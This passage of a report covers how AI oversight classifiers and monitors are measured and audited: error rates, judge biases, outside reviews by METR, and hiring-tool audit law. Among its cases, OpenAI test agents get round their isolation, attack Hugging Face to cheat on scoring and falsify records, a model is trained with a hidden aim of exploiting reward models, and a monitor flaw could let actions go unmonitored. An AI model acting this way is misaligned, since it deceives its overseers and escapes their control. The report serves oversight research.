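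The gap between 13.6 and 89 percent is far too large to be due to chance, but the study's design limits what can be concluded from it. Besides the artificial setting and Anthropic's stake in the result, each tester saw only one planted command, so it is unclear whether a minority of testers are consistently careful or a larger group pays attention occasionally. Anthropic does not state how many different commands it used. If there were only a few, the 89 percent would be based on far fewer than 1,053 separate judgements.

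The planted commands were also clearly dangerous. The branch deletion was harder to judge, because the same command would have been fine if the user had meant the shared branches. The study counted only harmful commands, so a gatekeeper that blocked everything would have scored 100 percent.

### Why most blocks can be wrong

Even a low false-positive rate can produce more wrong blocks than right ones if harmful actions are rare. Suppose that one in every 1,000 actions that reach the classifier is harmful (an assumed *base rate*). Among 100,000 actions, 100 would be harmful, and with a miss rate of 17 percent, the classifier would block 83 of them. It would also block 0.4 percent of the 99,900 harmless actions, or about 400. Only 83 of its 483 blocks, about one in six, would be right.

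In general, if *h* is the share of actions that are harmful, *m* the miss rate and *f* the false-positive rate,

share of blocks that are right = h(1 − m) / [h(1 − m) + (1 − h)f]

The result depends heavily on the base rate:

| Harmful actions | Correct blocks per 100,000 actions | Wrong blocks | Misses | Share of blocks that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 830 | 396 | 170 | 68% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 83 | 400 | 17 | 17% |
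| 1 in 10,000 | 8 | 400 | 2 | 2% |

The calculation combines error rates from different data: routine work by Anthropic's employees and 52 actions chosen because they were harmful. The uncertainty in the miss rate has a fairly small effect on the result. If one action in 1,000 is harmful, between 15 and 19 percent of blocks are correct for any miss rate between 9 and 30 percent.

Whether such a share is acceptable depends on the consequences of a wrong block. A coding agent usually only has to retry once. If a monitor with the same error rates closed customers' accounts, five out of six closures would be mistakes.

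#### Estimating the base rate from the blocks

A company might hope to work out how often its agents attempt something harmful from the number of blocks. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, use a standard correction for this kind of problem. Applied to a gatekeeper, it is

true share of harmful actions = (share blocked − f) / (1 − m − f)

With 483 blocks in 100,000 actions, this gives (0.483% − 0.4%) / 0.826, or about 0.1 percent, which is the assumed rate of one in 1,000. But if the false-positive rate were 0.3 percent, the estimate would be 2.2 in 1,000, and if it were 0.5 percent, the estimate would be negative. Both false-positive rates are within the interval for auto mode, so counting blocks is almost useless for estimating how common harmful actions are.

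The correction works better for graders, because right and wrong answers are both common. Suppose a grader passes 30 percent of wrong answers and fails 10 percent of right ones. If half the answers are right, it will pass 60 percent of them all. The correction recovers the true share of right answers if people have labelled enough answers to establish the grader's two error rates. In one of Lee and colleagues' examples, getting an interval narrower than ten percentage points takes about 200 labelled answers.

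### Finding the misses

Users notice wrong blocks because their work stops, but a miss looks like any other approval. In the example with 100,000 actions, the classifier allows about 99,500, of which 17 are harmful. About 84 percent of random samples of 1,000 approvals would contain no misses, so a clean sample is very weak evidence that the classifier works. Reviewers would have to read about 17,500 approvals for a 95 percent chance of finding at least one miss.

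Reviewers find more misses if they concentrate on suspicious approvals, such as commands that delete data or retries after a block. In auto mode, they can also focus on actions that the first stage stopped and the second released. At the March error rates, this group would contain about 8,100 of the approvals and 10 of the 17 misses. A sample of 1,000 from it would include 1.3 misses on average, more than seven times as many as an equally large sample of all approvals.

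To estimate the total number of misses, the operator also has to sample the other 91,400 approvals, because otherwise it would overlook whatever the first stage fails to catch. It then has to weight the results. If reviewers read 1,000 actions from each group, each miss they find among the released actions represents about 8 in the full traffic, and each miss among the others represents about 91. Without these weights, the enriched sample would make the gatekeeper look much worse than it is.

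The people who label the sample should not know what the overseer decided, since a verdict of "allowed" can make a doubtful action seem acceptable. They should get blocked and allowed actions in mixed order, and at least two of them should label each action independently. *When "Do Not" Is Not Deny* (2026) used blind, independent labelling to study the security rules that developers write for coding agents. A classifier had sorted the rules into three groups, and the researchers took 60 from each. Two people labelled all 180 without seeing the classifier's answers or each other's, and the researchers weighted the results by the size of each group.

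Labellers should record whether each action went beyond what the user authorised and whether the overseer could have determined that from its input. If auto mode lets an agent delete a job because the overseer's input does not show that the agent invented the job number, giving the overseer better instructions will not help.

The operator can also plant commands it knows to be harmful and count how many the gatekeeper blocks. This measures the miss rate directly, without a search through thousands of approvals. The test doesn't need to cause any harm. In the tester study, Anthropic changed only the text of the prompt, so approving it ran nothing dangerous. But planted cases cover only the harms somebody thought of, and they tend to be more obvious than real ones. The operator should base some of them on past incidents and keep them from the people who tune the gatekeeper.

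### How many cases are enough?

An operator needs to test a gatekeeper on 299 independent harmful cases without a single miss to show, with 95 percent confidence, that its miss rate is below 1 percent. By the same formula as for missing records, a gatekeeper with a 1 percent miss rate has a less than 5 percent chance of catching them all. If the gatekeeper misses one case, the operator needs 473 cases in total, and if it misses two, 628. Even catching all 52 of Anthropic's overeager actions would have shown only that the miss rate was below about 6 percent.

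The example test for non-maleficence given earlier allowed 10 misses in 200 cases. A gatekeeper that only just passed could have a true miss rate from about 3 to 9 percent, so an operator who needs to be confident of staying below 5 percent has to set a stricter limit or use more cases.

Repeating a test case gives less information about the error rate than adding a new one. Anthropic reports an outside test in which 72 scenarios were run ten times each, and none of the 720 attempts to hijack an agent in auto mode succeeded. If the attempts were independent, the true success rate would probably be below 0.4 percent. But if an agent that resists a scenario once nearly always resists it again, the test is closer to 72 cases, and the upper limit is about 4 percent.

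Repeats are still useful for measuring consistency, but having few of them is a problem there too. *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (2026) tested AI reviewers on faulty code changes, and twenty repeats could establish only that the main model's verdicts changed less than about 16 percent of the time.

An operator should report error rates separately for each kind of action and each group of users, because an average can hide large differences. Suppose 90 percent of requests are in English, and the overseer wrongly blocks 0.3 percent of acceptable requests in English and 1.3 percent of those in other languages. The overall rate is 0.4 percent, although acceptable requests in other languages are blocked more than four times as often as those in English. Separate reports require more data. To show a miss rate below 1 percent for each of five kinds of harmful action, the operator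 needs about 1,500 cases in total, and the overseer must catch all of them.

### Measuring again after a change

Auto mode has had a new default model and new inputs since March 2026, so the 17 percent figure no longer applies to the current version. Biosecurity screening results suggest how much changing the model can matter. In *BioFirewall* (2026), five models screened the same stand-ins for toxins. Claude Haiku 4.5 caught 1 percent of them, Claude Opus 4.8 caught 38 percent, and DeepSeek-v4-flash caught 78 percent but also flagged 18 percent of the harmless items.

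These rates exclude cases that a model declined to assess, so the figure for Opus 4.8 covers only 29 toxin stand-ins. An operator has to decide in advance how to count refusals. If a gatekeeper blocks every action for which it gets no usable answer, a refusal to assess a harmful action counts as catching it, and a refusal to assess a harmless action counts as a false positive.

The overseer's error rates should also be measured again when the governed system is replaced, even if the overseer hasn't changed. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, measured how well judges recognised right and wrong answers from two models. The study used Youden's J, which is one minus the sum of the two error rates, so 0 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. On biology questions, one judge scored 0.38 on answers from Qwen 2.5 but only 0.09 on answers from Gemma 3. When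 Fiedler used error rates measured on one model's answers to correct the results for both, one comparison ranked the weaker model first with high confidence.

The format of the test matters as well. In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) had models rate code changes. GPT-5 scored working code above broken code in 99 percent of pairs when it rated its own changes in a fresh conversation, but in only 89 percent when it wrote and rated the code in the same reply. A test on another model's code would have missed this drop, because those ratings stayed accurate in either format. A company should therefore test its overseer on actions by the system the overseer will govern, presented exactly as they will be in use.

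### Biases of judge models

A judge model is biased if something that should not matter changes its verdicts in a consistent way. In *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026) gave judges pairs of answers, one known to be better, then changed a single detail and asked again. They also sent the unchanged prompts again and subtracted the verdicts that changed anyway. The table shows how many verdicts per 100 each detail changed.

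| Change | Five judges from 2026 | Two judges from 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Swapping the order of the answers | 1–6 | 21 and 37 |
| Claiming that most people prefer the worse answer | 1–6 | 3 and 15 |
| Rewriting one answer in an emotional tone | 29–38 | 17 and 30 |
| Adding an invented citation to the better answer | 26–35 | 7 and 14 |
| Padding the better answer | 10–19 | 4 and 7 |

Order bias, the best-known kind, has almost disappeared from the newer judges, but they react at least as strongly to tone. When the better answer was rewritten in an emotional tone, the typical 2026 judge's accuracy fell from 97 to 30 percent. Some of these reactions may be justified, since the citations were fake and the emotional rewrites may also have made the answers less clear. Judges can also differ in the direction of their bias. In *Judging the Judges* (2026), most models preferred longer answers, while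 Claude Sonnet 4 preferred shorter ones.

Companies that want cheaper overseers may bring back the old bias from answer order. Lukassen and colleagues also tested eight models that return only a probability for each option. These models cost 1/37 as much as the typical 2026 judge, but swapping the answers changed 8% to 24% of their verdicts. Asking with the answers in both orders and averaging the probabilities removes this bias but doubles the cost.

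Evidence is mixed on whether AI judges prefer their own output. *MM-JudgeBias* (2026) reports that judges of images and text score their own answers higher, but a model may do so because its answers are better. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026), Chae, Kim and colleagues removed differences in writing style by having ten models choose sets of story elements from a fixed list and then rate the sets. When the sets weren't labelled by who chose them, the study found no general preference for a judge's own choices, after allowing for the quality of the sets and the strictness of each judge.

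The bias returned when the sets were labeled. Sets marked as the judge's own scored about 0.4 points higher on a seven-point scale than sets marked as another model's, whether or not the label was true. In Khullar and colleagues' tests on code, explicitly stating who wrote the code made little difference, but the code's position in the conversation mattered. In one setting, a model was five times as likely to approve an unsafe change if the change appeared as the model's own earlier output.

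Both results are reasons for the operator to remove the author's name and have the overseer judge each action in a fresh conversation, as auto mode's separate classifier does. The biases in the table were found in comparisons between two answers, so a gatekeeper may not have them. The operator can check with the earlier test, which adds irrelevant details to stored inputs.

### Choosing the comparison

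An overseer with a 17 percent miss rate may improve safety or reduce it, depending on what it replaces. Anthropic says the classifier in auto mode is much safer than having no permission checks, but arguably worse than carefully examining every command.

| Alternative | Harmful actions that run, out of 100 | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| No oversight | 100 | By definition |
| A person clicking through prompts | 86, rising to about 95 after fifty or more prompts | Tester study |
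| Auto mode | 11 | Same commands as in the tester study |
| Auto mode | 17 | 52 real overeager actions, March 2026 |
| A careful person | Unknown | Neither study measured this |

Only the tester study compares people and the classifier on the same commands. The 17 percent comes from harder cases, and tired people might also do worse than 86 percent on those.

For many users, the realistic alternative is little or no oversight. Anthropic reports that a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start with permission checks switched off. It also found that, among sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, serious harm the user had not explicitly requested occurred in 6.3 percent of those with manual approval and 2.4 percent of those in auto mode. These sessions were real work, but users chose their own mode, and those who chose auto mode may have had different tasks.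 A model graded the harm, so its errors affect both figures.

Comparing the gatekeeper with a careful human reviewer matters most for commands that could damage systems customers rely on, where Anthropic still recommends that users review the agent's actions themselves. A company that plans to replace such reviewers should first measure how often they are wrong. It can mix the planted cases used to test the gatekeeper into the reviewers' normal work, at the normal pace, and count the harmful commands they approve and the harmless ones they refuse.

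## Bringing in outside auditors

A company that evaluates its own gatekeeper chooses the test cases, labels them and decides who sees the results, so customers and regulators have good reason to want a check by someone with no stake in the outcome. How much an outside auditor can find out depends largely on the terms the auditor and the company agree on before the audit begins.

### The steps of an audit

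The examples in this table are invented. They concern the company whose coding agent deleted a team's shared branches.

| Step | What it settles | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Which systems, period and questions the audit covers | Every command the agent ran from April to June |
| Criteria | What the auditor compares the evidence with | The written rules, and a miss rate below 5 percent |
| Access | What the auditor may see, run and ask | Stored inputs, archived rules, the model and the staff |
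| Evidence | What the auditor collects and how | 1,000 approvals the auditor draws at random, plus planted harmful commands |
| Finding | Whether the evidence meets each criterion | Met, not met or undecidable, with the uncertainty |
| Response | What the company will do, and by when | The security manager will rewrite two rules by 1 September |
| Follow-up | Whether the remedy worked | The auditor reruns the failed cases on the new version |

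An audit's scope can determine its result. An audit of auto mode that covered only the classifier's decisions could report a low miss rate even if a user's careless permission rule let harmful commands bypass the classifier every day. The example therefore covers every command the agent ran.

Auditors can take some criteria from a gatekeeper's written rules, but criteria are much harder to find for the risk that a model will work against its developers. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) warns that the science is not yet advanced enough to support the auditing people are discussing, because nobody has a settled method for measuring whether a model might try to undermine human control. Companies also rarely make structured claims about risk that an outsider could confirm or refute. Cotra's warning draws on experience at METR, the evaluation organisation that reviews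 such claims for several developers.

The last two steps are the easiest to leave out. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* shows how they can work. Anthropic's February 2026 report argued that there was very little risk of catastrophe from its models automating research, and METR concluded that the report did not adequately support this. METR (2026) later published its original review with an updated one that anticipated Anthropic's changes to the report, along with a list of the differences between the two reviews. METR also promised a further update if the public version of Anthropic's report changed in ways that affected its opinion. Readers can therefore follow the criticism, the response and the auditor's view of the response.

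### Auditing against ethical principles

Financial auditors can check a company's accounts against detailed accounting standards, but many companies that use AI have only a list of ethical principles. *Ethics-based auditing* is a structured process for assessing whether an organisation or system has behaved consistently with such principles. A company that adopts undemanding principles can pass easily.

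Mökander, Schuett and colleagues (2023), in *Auditing Large Language Models*, divide the work into three audits:

- A *governance audit* examines the organisation that develops the model, including how it manages risk and who is responsible for decisions.
- A *model audit* examines the model itself after its initial training and before release, including its capabilities, limits and training data.
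- An *application audit* examines a product built on the model, including its purpose and its effects on people over time.

For auto mode, the governance audit would cover who at Anthropic can change the default rules and what happens after an incident. The model audit would test Claude Sonnet 5, the classifier's current default model, independently of any particular use. The application audit would examine the classifier with the rules and exceptions that a particular customer has added. All three are necessary because a customer can weaken a sound model with a badly written exception, and an audit of that customer would reveal nothing about other customers. Mökander and colleagues intend each audit's results to inform the other two, so that auditors can check products for weaknesses found in the underlying model.

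In *Operationalising AI Governance through Ethics-Based Auditing*, Mökander and Floridi (2022) tested how ethics-based auditing works in practice by observing the pharmaceutical company AstraZeneca for 12 months as it prepared for and went through an audit. Earlier research had concentrated on metrics and ways of displaying them, but the company's main difficulties were those of running any large organisation: applying one standard across units that made their own decisions, settling what the audit covered, getting staff to change how they worked, and measuring whether anything had improved.

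A company with several gatekeepers would probably face the same difficulties. One department might call its command filter an AI system while another calls it a security rule and leaves it out of the audit. The case study covers a single company, which also funded Mökander's doctoral research. Because measuring outcomes was one of the difficulties, the study gives little evidence on whether the audit improved any AI system.

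### Four levels of assurance

Two audits can both find no serious problems and still deserve very different amounts of trust. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes a scale to show the difference. The paper defines frontier AI auditing as rigorous third-party work in which auditors use deep and secure access to non-public information to verify leading developers' claims about safety and security, and to evaluate their systems and practices against relevant standards.

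Their four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) differ in how much the auditor has to take on trust.

| Level | How the auditor works | What the auditor can conclude | Status in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Audits a system for a limited time, relying heavily on information from the company | Whether claims about that system hold, if the company's information is accurate | Best current practice; proposed baseline for all frontier AI |
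| AAL-2 | Sees more non-public information and relies less on the company's statements | Whether claims about risk across the company hold, with fewer assumptions | Near-term goal for the most advanced developers |
| AAL-3 | Examines the full range of relevant systems and processes, taking little for granted | Whether the claims hold more generally, though serious deception is still possible | Not yet feasible |
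| AAL-4 | Verifies continuously, with methods designed to withstand deception | That the company has not deceived the auditor about anything significant | Not yet feasible |

At the lowest level of scrutiny, an auditor of a gatekeeper might accept the operator's log as complete and check only whether the logged decisions followed the rules. That audit would miss any decision the software had left out of the log.

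Brundage and colleagues also want auditors to look at the whole company. They warn against *abstraction errors*, in which an auditor tests one component and draws conclusions about the organisation. An auditor who tested only Anthropic's bioweapon filters, for example, could have found that they worked without learning that they were off for contractors.

Findings also go out of date. Brundage and colleagues recommend that auditors list the assumptions behind each finding, and that the finding lapse automatically if one of them stops being true. For example, an April 2026 audit of auto mode would have lapsed when Anthropic replaced the classifier's default model. Brundage and colleagues also recommend periodic reviews of matters that change slowly, such as governance, along with extra reviews after a release or incident and automated monitoring of settings that change often.

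Several of the paper's contributors work for organisations that assess AI systems, including METR and Apollo Research, and would benefit from more demand for audits. They acknowledge that audits are costly, qualified auditors are too few, and companies need meaningful standards to be audited against. The scale is most useful for reading audit reports. A reader cannot place a report on the scale unless the report states what the auditor accepted from the company without checking.

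### Black-box, white-box and on-site access

| | Black-box | White-box | On-site |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the auditor gets | Inputs and outputs | Also the model's weights and internal activity | Internal code, documents, records and staff |
| What it can reveal about an overseer | Error rates on cases the auditor chooses | Shortcuts, and the causes of wrong verdicts | Actions that never reach the overseer, and warnings that staff ignored |
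| What it tends to miss | Failures that nobody thought to test | How the company configures and uses the overseer | Whatever the company keeps off limits |

Black-box access is the easiest to arrange and exposes the fewest secrets. It is enough to measure a gatekeeper's miss rate or to run an automated auditor such as Petri against a model. Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) argue in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that black-box access leaves too much hidden. An auditor with the weights can calculate, rather than guess, which changes to an input are most likely to cause a failure. The auditor can also train a copy of the model further to check for abilities that ordinary prompts do not bring out.

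An experiment at Anthropic gives this argument some support. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues trained a model with the hidden aim of exploiting known flaws in reward models. Four teams then tried to discover the aim. The three teams with access to the model's weights and training data succeeded, and the team that could only send prompts failed. Four teams are too few to measure the advantage of this access, and because the successful teams also had the training data, the experiment cannot show how much the weights alone contributed.

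Neither kind of access to the model shows how the company has connected it to the rest of its systems. In a pilot from 21 July to 11 August 2026, METR and the nonprofit Redwood Research each sent a researcher to examine OpenAI's internal monitoring system, which oversees the company's own AI agents. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that the researchers could study internal code and documents and talk to some technical staff. They found several weaknesses, including one that could have let agents keep hundreds of actions from being monitored.

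A test that fed sample transcripts to the monitor would not have found that weakness, however many samples it used, because the monitor's error rate covers only the actions it receives. To find out whether some actions bypass the monitor, an auditor has to trace the path that actions take through the company's systems.

Companies worry that visiting auditors will take trade secrets to competitors. OpenAI had the two researchers accompanied on site and gave them devices that never left the building. Casper and colleagues recommend physical precautions like these, along with legal agreements and software that lets an auditor run tests on a model without copying it.

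On-site access may not include every detail of the model. According to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, Anthropic has given six METR employees office space, company hardware and access similar to that of its own risk assessors, but it withholds customer data, legally privileged information and the architecture of its models. An audit report should therefore list what the auditor could open and run, because a phrase such as "deep access" could describe very different arrangements.

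### METR's review of Anthropic's misalignment claim

A model is *misaligned* if it pursues aims that its developers did not intend. In a report published in August 2026, Anthropic argued that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models was low as of July. It had rated the same risk "very low" in its previous report, as the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) points out.

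Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) builds the argument from eight numbered claims. These include that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities (the ability to do harm unnoticed), that severe, pervasive misalignment is very unlikely to have escaped the company's tests, and that monitoring and other safeguards would probably limit the harm from several other kinds of misalignment. The argument has more structure than Cotra found in most companies' statements, but it uses words such as "unlikely" and "low", which don't give an auditor a number to test.

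In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed Anthropic's argument on behalf of METR. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right about the level of risk, but mainly because its models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They gave much less credit to the safeguards and to the training meant to align the models. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that the assessment methods would have detected a higher risk.

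Their reason for agreeing that the risk is low matters more than the agreement. If safeguards keep the risk low, it may stay low as models improve. But if it is low because the models have limited abilities, each more capable model weakens the argument, and the company needs a new assessment before relying on the old conclusion.

Anthropic's internal version of the report contained examples that the public version left out. These examples led Jurkovic and colleagues to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Even this modest access to private material changed their assessment of an overseer.

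Jurkovic and colleagues relied entirely on the internal report and did not examine the monitors themselves, so they could judge whether Anthropic's evidence supported its conclusion but not whether the evidence was complete. Their review reaches at most the first level of the scale that Brundage and colleagues propose. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or redacted any passage, but it redacted nothing. After seeing the company's comments, the reviewers made small changes to wording and method but did not change their conclusions.

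METR had much more access when it reviewed the same report's section on AI that automates research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR again agreed that the catastrophic risk had been low, but thought Anthropic's models might already have crossed the company's own early warning threshold. Such a threshold is a firmer criterion for an auditor than a word like "low", because the company committed to it in advance.

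Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is not independent enough. Some METR staff have close social ties to employees of AI companies, and METR shares a research centre with some of them, as METR discloses. Gyges argues that an accountant with such ties would have to withdraw from an audit, that METR has too few people for the job, and that Anthropic can revoke any authority it grants METR.

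A month later, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced new terms. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings on risks, incidents and practices, but it can require narrow redactions, which METR may criticise in public without revealing what they cover. These terms address the right to publish but not Gyges's other objections, since Anthropic still chooses its evaluators and lets them in voluntarily.

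METR's record is some evidence against the suspicion that it protects the company. It published the finding that Anthropic's February report did not support its conclusion, and later the finding that a threshold might have been crossed. But an evaluator willing to criticise a company would still need a law to compel it to act, such as those proposed in Congress to place government evaluators inside AI companies.

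### The investigation at OpenAI

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking skills attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes what outside investigators could establish about the attack. OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents from one another, but about 1,200 found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 joined the attack. They seem to have attacked mainly to learn how the test was scored so that they could cheat.

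Two METR employees, Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra, carried out the investigation with Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research. They spent six days at OpenAI over three visits between 29 July and 16 August and published their report on 26 August. They had agreed with the company on seven questions, covering which models took part, what instructions they had, what they did and why, whether they concealed it, how they worked together, and, at OpenAI's request, whether the test itself had contributed.

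The repeat visits improved the evidence considerably. The investigators began with about 285 transcripts that OpenAI had found by searching for signs of the intrusion, a method that can overrepresent the agents that attacked. When the investigators pointed out that the data was incomplete, OpenAI supplied 1,196 transcripts, including some duplicates, from a simple search for agents that had used the main message board.

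To check how complete the new set was, the investigators drew 100 messages at random and looked for the action that had produced each one. They concluded that the agents in their data accounted for well over 95 percent of the activity on that board. But some transcripts had gaps, and the agents had falsified a small part of the records.

#### Relying on AI to read the records

Many of the roughly 1,300 transcripts were millions of tokens long, far more than three people could read in six days. The investigators had agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, do most of the reading, and the agents produced well over a thousand pages of analysis. People then checked selected passages. OpenAI provided the computing for free, and the investigators estimate they used about $400,000 worth.

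The AI readers made mistakes that went unnoticed for some time. One left a large amount of data out of a draft chart, and another reported nonexistent differences between two datasets. The readers also tended to accept the point of view of the agent whose transcript they were reading. One reader failed to make clear that an agent's conduct was malicious and deceptive.

GPT-5.6 Sol had taken part in the attack and accounted for about 5 percent of the activity. METR saw no sign that the model lied in its analysis but was not confident that it would have detected a lie. A second model from another developer could have provided a useful check by reading a random sample of the same transcripts, though OpenAI would have had to give that model access to its data.

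#### The terms and what they left out

OpenAI could redact any non-public information except the general scope and terms of the work. It removed some figures and details of how the main model was trained, and limited direct quotations from the agents' reasoning to thirty, down from more than a hundred in the private report. METR states that, apart from redactions noted in the text, OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions.

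The more serious limits came from the scope. OpenAI restricted the investigation to the period from 26 June to 13 July, and nearly all the data came from 7 July or later. By OpenAI's account, agents had used unauthorised message boards in training since May, and the intrusion into its own systems continued after 13 July. The investigators could not examine either. They also could not assess whether the company's safeguards had worked, the extent of the security breach, or whether the planned remedies were adequate.

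They also had no access to the main model, which OpenAI had deactivated and locked away after the incident. Although they worked inside the building, they could not send it a prompt and see what it did, as ordinary customers can with a released model.

The investigators also acknowledge that they knew a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders after future incidents, and that this affected some of their drafting and redaction decisions. They stand by their claims and conclusions. METR took no payment apart from the free computing. In a summary for Redwood, Greenblatt (2026) calls the sharing of the transcripts an excellent precedent.

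That defence is convincing for what the report covers. OpenAI supplied more data when the investigators asked for it, and the investigators published the limits of their work in enough detail for readers to judge it. But an investigation of the agents' behaviour does not replace an audit of the company's controls. The terms excluded the questions that matter most to anyone deciding whether to trust OpenAI's overseers, such as why monitoring did not stop the agents sooner.

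### What a legal mandate achieved in New York

A law requiring audits is one possible remedy when companies can refuse an audit or shape its terms. New York City has tried this for hiring software. Since July 2023, an employer that uses an automated tool to screen candidates for a job in the city must have had an independent auditor test the tool for bias within the past year. The employer must also publish a summary of the results and tell candidates about the tool.

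The auditor compares how often the tool selects people of different sexes, races and ethnicities:

impact ratio = selection rate for a group / selection rate for the most selected group

If a tool advances 30 of 100 women and 40 of 100 men, the ratio for women is 0.30 / 0.40 = 0.75. Employment lawyers often treat a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign, but the city's law sets no minimum. The ratio also only compares selection rates, so a useless tool that picked applicants at random would score close to 1.

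For *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024), 155 student investigators searched the websites of 391 employers for the required documents. They found audit reports from 18 employers, or fewer than 5 percent, and notices to candidates from 13.

These figures do not show that the other employers broke the law. The law covers only tools that substantially assist or replace human judgement, and employers largely decide for themselves whether theirs does. An outsider cannot tell whether an employer with no report uses no such tool, has decided that its tool falls outside the law, or is ignoring the law. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance". Nearly all the published reports had ratios above 0.8, perhaps because employers with worse results found reasons not to publish.

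Groves, Metcalf and colleagues (2024) reached a similar conclusion in *Auditing Work*, after interviewing 16 experts and practitioners. The law did not clearly define which tools it covered or who counted as an independent auditor, so vendors, employers and auditors settled these points among themselves. Auditors also struggled to get the data they needed.

Weak enforcement made the problem worse. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection acts mainly on complaints, but rejected applicants seldom know that software was involved. *Enforcement of Local Law 144* (Office of the New York State Comptroller, 2025) found that the department had received only two complaints about hiring tools in about two years. When the Comptroller's staff made test calls about hiring tools to the city's helpline, 75 percent did not reach the right place.

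The department had also reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The Comptroller's auditors reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential cases. It took this second audit to show that the city's overseers had missed most of the potential cases.

New York's experience shows what happens when a mandate lets companies decide whether they are covered and depends on complaints from people who lack the information to complain. It does not show that mandates fail in general. A law on AI overseers could avoid the first problem by requiring every operator in a defined field to file a statement, and any operator claiming an exemption to give its reasons. An inspector could then check a random sample of those claims.

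### Signs of a weak audit

Before reading the findings of an audit report, a customer or regulator should check who chose the scope. A gatekeeper's vendor can get a good result from an honest auditor by choosing which month, commands and test cases the auditor examines. Companies may have legitimate reasons to limit the scope, but the report should list what the auditor asked to examine and could not.

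An auditor who cannot publish gives outsiders almost nothing to rely on, and the right to publish may help little if the client removes the evidence. METR could freely share the main conclusions of its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions make the work harder to check, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

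METR was allowed to tell readers about the redactions and whether they affected its findings, but the terms for the pilot at OpenAI were stricter. The company received a 61-page report on its monitoring system, while the public got a broad summary. The evaluators could not independently disclose what OpenAI had removed, so a reader of that summary can't tell whether a missing subject was unimportant or redacted.

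An audit's findings may also lead to nothing because no one has to respond to them. OpenAI told the evaluators that it had fixed every weakness affecting its deployed safeguards, but the evaluators had not verified the fixes. New York's law lets an employer publish a poor ratio and keep using the tool, though other laws against discrimination still apply. A company that buys an audit of its gatekeeper can require a response in the contract by naming the manager who must answer each finding and setting a deadline for the auditor to retest.

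## Using AI systems as auditors

Qualified auditors are scarce, and the records they have to read keep growing. METR's investigators could cover roughly 1,300 transcripts in six days at OpenAI only because AI agents did most of the reading. A company could also have a model audit its gatekeeper every week. But that model can be wrong too, so something has to check it. If another model does, that model also needs an auditor, and so on without end. Whoever commissions the audit has to decide where to stop and what to accept without proof.

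### Where the regress can stop

The most direct option is for people to check a sample of the AI auditor's work. Suppose the auditor reads 10,000 of the gatekeeper's approvals and reports that 40 were wrong. Reviewers can reread the 40 to learn how many are false alarms, but this tells them nothing about harmful approvals among the other 9,960. If they also read 300 of those at random and find no harmful ones, they can be 95 percent confident that fewer than 1 percent of the 9,960 are harmful, which could still be almost 100 approvals.

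Tests with known answers, such as harmful approvals planted in the log, measure how often an AI auditor misses faults, as they do for a gatekeeper. They don't show how well the auditor would handle faults unlike the planted ones or a new version of the governed system. In *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents*, Li (2026) had three AI judges assess code changes by 35 coding agents on the same 250 tasks. One judge, GPT-6 Sol, accepted between 2 and 69 percent of an agent's failed changes, depending on the agent. All three judges tended to accept more of the failed changes from more capable agents, even when Li compared agents on the same task. When Li used error rates measured on an agent's old version to correct the judges' scores for its new version, the average error in comparing the two versions rose from 3.8 to 19.5 percentage points.

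Some checks do not need a model. A short program can confirm that every deletion held for review has a matching human approval, and anyone can read the program and rerun it. Ghanem and Al-Bander (2026), in *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?*, point out that such a program may still read the same incomplete records as the system it checks. The program also cannot answer questions it was not written to check, such as whether the instruction "clean up old branches" authorised a deletion.

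Another option is for an independent organisation to run the AI auditor and answer for its results. Brundage and colleagues recommend that auditors disclose their financial relationships and observe cooling-off periods when they move to or from the industry. They also want standard terms of engagement, so that companies cannot shop for a lenient auditor. These safeguards protect the organisation's judgement from commercial pressure, but an honest organisation can still use a model with the same weaknesses as the gatekeeper.

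Ghanem and Al-Bander grade an audit's independence from 0 to 3 on each of three questions: who controls the auditor, which technical components it shares with the audited system, and who could have altered the evidence. The overall grade is the lowest of the three. An auditor controlled by a regulator would still get a 0 if it used the same model as the audited system and relied on that system's account of its own conduct.

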